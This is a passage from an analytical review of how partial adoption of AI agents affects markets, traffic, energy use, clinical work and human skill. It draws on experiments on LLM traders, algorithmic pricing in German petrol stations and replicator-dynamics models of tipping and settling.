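If language models trade for people, their effect in the two-type model depends on whether they extrapolate more or less than the people they replace. Two experiments from 2025 suggest different answers. In one of them, *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested language models in a market design that reliably produces bubbles among people. The models did not consistently produce large bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's, which suggests that adoption should make a market more stable.

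del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, found more human-like behaviour. They tested markets with positive feedback, where high forecasts push the price up, as they do for shares. They also tested markets with negative feedback, where high forecasts lead producers to supply more and the price falls. Language models with a memory of three periods reproduced the broad difference that people show between the two. If models follow trends as people do, replacing people with them would change little on average.

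The low variety that Henning and colleagues observed could still affect stability. In the two-type model, traders who switch at different times move the market towards its threshold gradually, but copies of the same AI model may all switch together. This would be much like the agents with the same information who all changed roads at once.

Researchers have begun to mix different models in the same market. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) uses fourteen leading models, and one of its mixed markets has 12 agents running on DeepSeek and 12 running on GPT. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) runs five agents on each of three small models and examines how the presentation of news changes which agents trade. A model with a third of the agents may therefore supply much more or less than a third of the orders. This second study is poorly suited to testing stability because large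 standing background orders keep the agents from moving the price much.

All four of these experiments use only language models as traders, so they show what full adoption might look like but don't test mixed markets. A direct test would vary the number of language models among human traders while keeping the market size fixed, and then disturb the price.

A test of how partial adoption affects market stability would need to account for traders' cash as well as their numbers. In the prediction markets of *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), people and AI agents trade on whether scientific findings will hold up. Each agent starts with $500, twenty times the $25 each person gets, and the designers adjusted the market's other settings to balance the influence of the two groups.

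### German petrol stations

The best evidence on pricing comes from real sellers. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied every station's prices from January 2016 to December 2018. Stations do not announce their use of such software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival's prices. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017.

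Stations with no competitor in their postcode area gained nothing measurable from adopting an algorithm. Where two stations competed, margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) did not change if only one adopted, but rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, if both did. The size of the increase is uncertain, since a 2020 draft by Assad and the same co-authors put it at 28%. The pattern held in the version published by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), where margins in markets of two or three stations rose only if all of them adopted.

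Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. By then, each station had become more likely to respond to a rival's price cut immediately with its own, and the more expensive station undercut the cheaper one less often. A cut that the rival matches immediately wins few customers, so neither station has much reason to try it. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign that the algorithms had to learn this behavior.

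Among pairs of neighbouring stations here, buyers are no worse off when one station uses the software than when neither does, and are harmed only when both do. If a share p of stations in two-station markets adopts at random, both stations have the software in p² of those markets. Using the 38% figure for markets where both adopt, the average margin is about 3% higher at 30% adoption, 10% higher at 50% and 24% higher at 80%, so most of the harm comes late in adoption. It comes later still with three stations to a market, because when half the stations have adopted, all three have done so in only one market in eight.

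### Why a human rival can keep prices down

Laboratory experiments show what happens when a market has both human and algorithmic sellers. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), two or three firms sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheapest firm. Firms could charge any whole number from 0 to 5. Competition should bring the price down to 1, while a price of 4 maximises joint profit. The algorithms had learned by trial and error against one another and did not keep learning while playing people. The table gives average market prices.

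| Firms using an algorithm | Two-firm markets | Three-firm markets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 3.97 | 2.48 |
| 3 | – | 2.26 |

The two-firm results match the German ones. One algorithm made no significant difference, and two came close to the maximum. With three firms, the first algorithm appears to have made the market more competitive, but that evidence is weaker (p = 0.07, with only seven independent groups on each side of the comparison). Adding a second algorithm clearly raised prices again, while the difference between two and three algorithms was well within chance.

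The algorithm's strategy explains much of this. It charges 4 as long as everyone else does. After any deviation it charges 1, and it returns to 4 only after a round in which all firms have charged 1. Two such algorithms recover from a mistake in two rounds. Two people facing one algorithm must both charge 1 and then return to 4 together, without being able to talk. Most groups never managed this, and prices stayed near 1.

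A person can also exploit the algorithm by charging 1, waiting for it to return to 4, and then charging 3 to take all the customers. Against two algorithms, this earns 20 and 180 in alternate rounds, an average of 100, compared with 80 for staying at 4. Against one algorithm, it earns an average of 105, compared with 120 for staying at 4. Werner estimates that 29% of people used this strategy in each case. When they do, the price buyers pay alternates between 1 and 3, which is less stable than a constant 4 but half as high on average.

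Partial adoption can therefore protect buyers, because a high price depends on every seller responding in a compatible way, and people often do not. The protection is weaker where people learn to respond that way. In Werner's all-human markets of three firms, the average price rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, which was about the same as the average with three algorithms.

### When one algorithm raises prices

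A more forgiving algorithm had the opposite effect. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, had three firms each choose between a high and a low price. In some markets, an algorithm ran one of the firms. It charged the high price in the first round. After that, it charged the high price if both rivals had done so in the previous round, with a probability of one half if only one had, and never if neither had.

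When participants knew only that there was a 50% chance of an algorithm in their market, firms chose the high price in the third game 51% of the time if an algorithm was present and 22% if it was not. When participants knew for certain whether one was present, the figures were 38% and 28%, a difference that was not significant. If one person tries the high price, this algorithm also chooses it half the time, whereas Werner's algorithm usually punishes anything short of full agreement. One adopter among three firms can therefore help or hurt buyers, depending on how readily its algorithm cooperates.

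The firm with the algorithm earned less than its rivals because people could undercut it while it kept its price high. Participants also misjudged whether they faced an algorithm. Those in all-human markets put the chance at 58% on average, while those in markets with an algorithm put it at 46%, apparently because they associated cooperation with people.

Software can also raise prices without learning or agreement. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* models firms that differ in how often they can change their prices. If one firm adopts faster technology, a slower rival has less to gain from cutting its price because the faster firm will respond quickly. All firms can then charge more. The difference in speed raises prices in this model, so partial adoption does not protect buyers.

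### What regulators can and cannot see

Werner notes that competition authorities in Germany, France and Britain have long worried that pricing algorithms could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between firms. His results support that concern mainly for small markets where most or all sellers use algorithms. An authority that examined a market with a single adopter might find nothing wrong and be too reassured. In Germany, even a market where both stations had adopted algorithms would have looked normal for most of the first year.

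Authorities also do not know how many sellers use algorithms. German petrol stations must report every price change to a public body in real time, but the reports do not show whether a person or a program set the price, so Assad and colleagues had to infer adoption from the stations' behaviour. A regulator with the same data can see margins rise without knowing whether one seller in a market uses an algorithm or all of them do.

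For trading, Bao and colleagues propose that firms register their algorithms with the market regulator, which could test them in experiments or simulations before approving them. Testing each algorithm alone would miss instability that comes from the mix of traders, so the tests would need to include human traders and rival algorithms in varying proportions. Changing the market's rules requires less knowledge of who is trading. Bao and colleagues describe an experiment by Aldrich and López Vargas (2020) that replaced continuous trading with auctions at short intervals, which removed much of the advantage of speed. Fewer participants chose sniper algorithms, participants spent less on speed, and prices were less volatile.

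## Does adoption pass through the middle or stop there?

The penetration rate p changes as people compare results. A household may get an automated agent after seeing its neighbours save money with one, and an owner may switch theirs off after seeing others do better without one. Whether a population passes through partial adoption or stays there depends on how the advantage of adopting changes as p rises.

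### Tipping or settling

Replicator dynamics turns this into an equation. If A(p) is an adopter's payoff minus a non-adopter's when a share p has adopted, then

rate of change of p = p(1 − p) × A(p).

The factor p(1 − p) appears because people learn by comparing themselves with someone of the other kind. Evolutionary biologists introduced this approach to model natural selection (Hofbauer and Sigmund, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, 2003), but it also describes people who copy whoever is doing better.

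Suppose A(p) = p − 0.4. If fewer than 40% have adopted, adopters do worse than others and their share falls to zero. Above this tipping point, they do better and everyone eventually adopts. A car's radio link could work like this, because it helps only if the car ahead has one too. With cars in random order, the car ahead has a link with probability p, so A(p) has this form if the radio costs 40% of what a permanent link would be worth.

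Now suppose A(p) = 0.4 − p. Adopting is an advantage when p is below 40% and a disadvantage when p is above it, so p settles at 40% and returns there after a disturbance. The "sniper" trading algorithms, which profit only while few traders use them, fit this pattern.

If adoption stops in the middle, any instability there becomes permanent. In the worked example of a road with degraded cooperative cruise control, traffic was unstable between about 4% and 94% adoption, so it would stay unstable if adoption settled at 40%. Drivers would have little reason to correct this, because the harm from a car that amplifies waves falls on the people behind it. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling studied either-or choices of this kind, in which one person's decision affects others. He quoted a magazine's prediction that hockey players would start wearing helmets only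 out of fear or because a rule made them.

Passing through the middle can also be slow. In the first case, a population that starts at 41% takes about 17 units of time to reach 90%, and spends more than a third of that getting from 41% to 45%, where adopters have almost no advantage.

A technology with a tipping point may never reach the middle. Baumann, Beyerer and Buck (2024), in *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic*, call this the chicken-and-egg problem of connected driving, because car owners benefit little until many nearby cars are also connected. They propose a cooperative function for bottlenecks, such as a roadblock, that offers some benefit at any penetration rate. If that benefit exceeds the cost of adopting even when p is close to zero, the initial barrier disappears.

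### Households that take turns

Electricity becomes more expensive when many households use it at once. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) gives an example in which two households want to run an appliance during the same ten hours. If both do, they push up the price and pay $500 each. If one waits until the other has finished, each pays $250 for electricity, and the one that waits also bears $300 of inconvenience, for a total of $550. Their combined cost falls from $1,000 to $800, but neither household gains by being the one that waits. If they took turns waiting, the cost to each would average $400.

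Perera and colleagues reduce this to a game in which each household loses 1 if both use their preferred time. If one moves to another time, it loses 1 + k and the other loses nothing, where k is the inconvenience of moving and lies between 0 and 1. Taking turns is worthwhile only if k is smaller than the probability that the game continues for another round, because the household that moves first benefits only if there is a next round.

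The artificial agents learn from the household's real costs plus an extra reward. An agent earns this reward only if it shifted when its appliance runs, at some cost to itself, and both its own costs and the population's were below average. It needs to know only total demand and prices, not other households' appliances or preferences. In simulations with k = 0.5 and a continuation probability of 0.51, populations without the extra reward mostly kept to their preferred times, while those with it took turns and cut their costs by about 25%.

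To study partial adoption, Perera and colleagues matched a population of adopters with a population of non-adopters. Both did better than they would have with no adopters, so early adopters were not penalised. But when the continuation probability was low, non-adopters gained more, because adopters were more likely to take the first inconvenient turn and the game might end before non-adopters reciprocated.

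The game's formulas give the size of this free-riding if the adopter always moves first and the non-adopter then takes turns. The table uses k = 0.5, and each household pays 1 per round if neither adopts. The last column also assumes that households meet in random pairs and that two adopters are equally likely to go first, so they pay 0.75 each on average. The study did not test these added assumptions.

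| Chance of another round | Adopter's cost | Non-adopter's cost | Share at which adoption settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 3% |
| 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 49% |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 92% |

Free-riding therefore produces the settling case, and the continuation probability determines where adoption stops. Perera and colleagues conclude that a household does better by adopting whatever the other household does, but they compare adopting with a world in which nobody adopts. In the first row, a household whose partner has already adopted pays 0.51 by staying out and 0.75 by joining. However, nothing in this game makes partial adoption fragile, so stopping there only forgoes further savings.

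A company can do the reverse by making it unattractive to stay out. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) models drivers who decide each day whether to choose their own route or let a fleet operator choose it. Suppose everyone in the earlier example of two identical roads has joined the fleet, and each morning the operator picks one road at random and sends 60% of cars down it. Trips then take 68 minutes on that road and 52 on the other. A driver who leaves the fleet doesn't know which road will be slower that day and averages 60 minutes.

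The operator can keep its most reluctant members by always giving them the 52-minute trips and giving the slower ones to people who would rather sit in an automated car for 68 minutes than drive for 60. It also has to vary which road is busy, because otherwise anyone could leave and take the faster one. Jamróz and colleagues find that when drivers' attitudes to automation vary, an operator that wants the largest market share should make its routing unpredictable in this way. Adoption can then reach 100%, but travel times remain erratic.

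### Shallow use by everyone

"Partial adoption" has a different meaning in Ercole (2026), in *The partial adoption trap*, which models doctors whose hospital introduces an AI tool meant to change how a whole clinic works. The main example is software that transcribes consultations and writes the notes. Doctors choose among three strategies:

- rejection, which means not using the tool
- partial adoption, which means saving time on notes but otherwise working as before
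- genuine adoption, which means reorganising appointments around the time saved

The larger benefits, such as shorter waiting times, appear only when enough doctors reorganise their work that booking systems and staff routines change too.

Rejection does not last in this model, because partial use benefits doctors immediately. Under the conditions Ercole considers most plausible, there are two stable outcomes. Either every doctor adopts genuinely or every doctor adopts partially. The tipping point is where a doctor's share of the clinic-wide benefit equals the extra disruption of genuine adoption plus the private convenience the doctor gives up.

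Suppose the clinic-wide benefit appears abruptly once effective adoption reaches 60%, and a partial adopter counts as 0.2 of a genuine one. The tipping point is then where half the doctors are genuine adopters and the rest are partial adopters, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If fewer are genuine adopters, doctors drift back to partial use until the clinic is stuck with only partial adopters. Every doctor then uses the tool, so the ordinary adoption rate is 100%, but effective adoption is only 20%.

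In the trap, each doctor combines old and new ways of working, much as every driver is partly automated in one of the traffic models, so the population is not a mix of adopters and non-adopters. The mixture of genuine and partial adopters at the tipping point is unstable, so this is a tipping case. It gives no reason to expect a population to stop with half its members automated.

Ercole assumes that the disruption caused by genuine adoption shrinks while effective adoption is above the threshold, and never increases again. A failed attempt that crosses the threshold for a while therefore makes the next one easier, unless it also destroys doctors' trust that the hospital will share the gains. The assumption that this change is permanent is debatable, since a clinic could presumably return to its old routines. In the model, introducing the tool to whole teams also helps, because a team can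 pass the tipping point even when the hospital as a whole is below it.

### When using AI erodes skill

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with both tipping and settling. People choose between working unaided and working with AI. In the simplest version, unaided work is worth as much as the person's skill, which grows towards 1 with practice and fades towards 0 with AI use. AI-assisted work is worth b − cp, where b is the basic benefit of AI and c is the loss of originality as more people produce similar work.

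Once skills have adjusted, average skill is 1 − p. If unaided workers have about average skill, the advantage of using AI is

A(p) = b − 1 + (1 − c)p.

With b = 0.7 and c = 0.25, lost skill matters more than lost originality, so the advantage rises with p and there is a tipping point at 40%. With b = 1.3 and c = 1.75, lost originality matters more, so adoption settles at 40%.

In the tipping case, adoption rises and falls at different values of b. With c = 0.25 and a little random switching, few people use AI until b reaches about 0.925, and then almost everyone does. If b later falls, most people keep using AI until b drops to about 0.325. Between these values, low and high adoption are both stable, just as free-flowing and jammed traffic can both be stable at the same density.

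The high-adoption state can be worse for everyone even while the AI is functioning. At b = 0.6, people in that state get about 0.35 each, compared with nearly 1 if almost everyone works unaided. Nobody gains by being the only one to return to unaided work, because their unaided work has become almost worthless.

This version exaggerates the effect, because people who still work unaided keep practising and stay more skilled than average. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person's skill, with skills and choices changing at similar speeds, the range with two stable states shrank to between 0.79 and 0.96.

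How much it shrinks depends on how long people stick with a choice compared with how quickly skills fade. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) estimates from a review of 53 studies that unused cognitive skills have a half-life of about 48 days. With that half-life, the formula of Frigerio and colleagues gives a skill gap between AI users and others of 9% of its maximum if choices last about a week, and 72% if they last six months. Long-lasting choices make it easier for a population to return to low adoption, but they also divide the population into experts and people who depend on AI.

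That division can be permanent. In simulations where adoption settled near 40%, average skill should be about 0.6 no matter how often people switched. Most people had middling skills when they switched often, but when they rarely switched, most were either highly skilled or had almost no skill left.

### If the agents fail

The path to high adoption matters most if the AI stops working, because people can then do only what their remaining skill allows. In the simple version of the model, average skill is 0.6 at 40% adoption and 0.1 at 90%. Measured by remaining skill, fragility rises steadily with adoption and has no peak in the middle.

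In this model, skill returns at the same rate as it fades. With a half-life of 48 days, people who had lost all their skill would need about 160 days of practice to regain 90% of it. They would go back to the AI after a short outage, but after a long one they might have regained enough skill to keep working without it. A temporary failure could therefore move the population permanently to low adoption.

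*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) assumes that learning requires some existing skill, so recovery is slower than in the previous model. By its equation, people who start with no skill take more than six times as long to regain half of it, if the learning rates are equal. In the paper's simulations, periodic AI failures left people with 2.7 times as much skill, because the failures forced them to practise. A highly reliable AI could therefore leave people least prepared for when it fails. But the calibration is weak, because Park and colleagues fitted the rate of forgetting in each of four fields, such as aviation and medicine, to a single observed decline.

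The evidence that AI use erodes skill is mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with twelve fraction problems went on to solve fewer problems without it, and skip more, than people who never had help. Because this effect appeared so quickly, it may reflect reduced effort more than lost ability. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students, whose homework scores rose after they adopted AI while their closed-book exam scores fell.

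Two studies of colonoscopy had conflicting results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study that compared procedures done without AI before and after AI was introduced. Experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the fall.

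In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after AI use. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of procedures before using AI and 30.0% afterward. Given the statistical uncertainty, a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. Most of the doctors had used AI in only about 100 procedures, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of years of dependence.

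Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT more closely resembled a sudden failure. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The study found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian users' output. But the ban came only about four months after ChatGPT's release, so few skills would have had time to fade.

### Data that would test the models

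The accounts of electricity use, health AI and skill loss are all models that were not fitted to records of real adoption. If a subsidised technology appears to stall at 40%, for example, the adoption curve alone could not show whether it has settled there or is moving slowly past a tipping point.

A better test would give agents to different shares of households in similar neighbourhoods and compare the costs of adopters and non-adopters in each. If the adopters' advantage grows as their share rises, adoption should tip. If it shrinks and turns negative, adoption should settle partway. In hospitals, researchers would need to record how doctors use a tool as well as how many have it. Ercole predicts that the tools with the greatest potential benefit to the whole system will have the shallowest use.

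Testing the skill model requires following the same people's AI use over time and regularly measuring what they can do without it. Frigerio and colleagues predict a wider skill gap where people stick with their choices for longer. Krakauer, whose model of a single user also has two stable states, proposes steadily raising and then lowering a tool's availability to the same people. In that model, a well-trained user loses the skill when availability reaches 0.87 of its maximum and regains it only when availability falls to about 0.38. If people regained the skill at the same availability at which they lost it, that would be evidence against history dependence.
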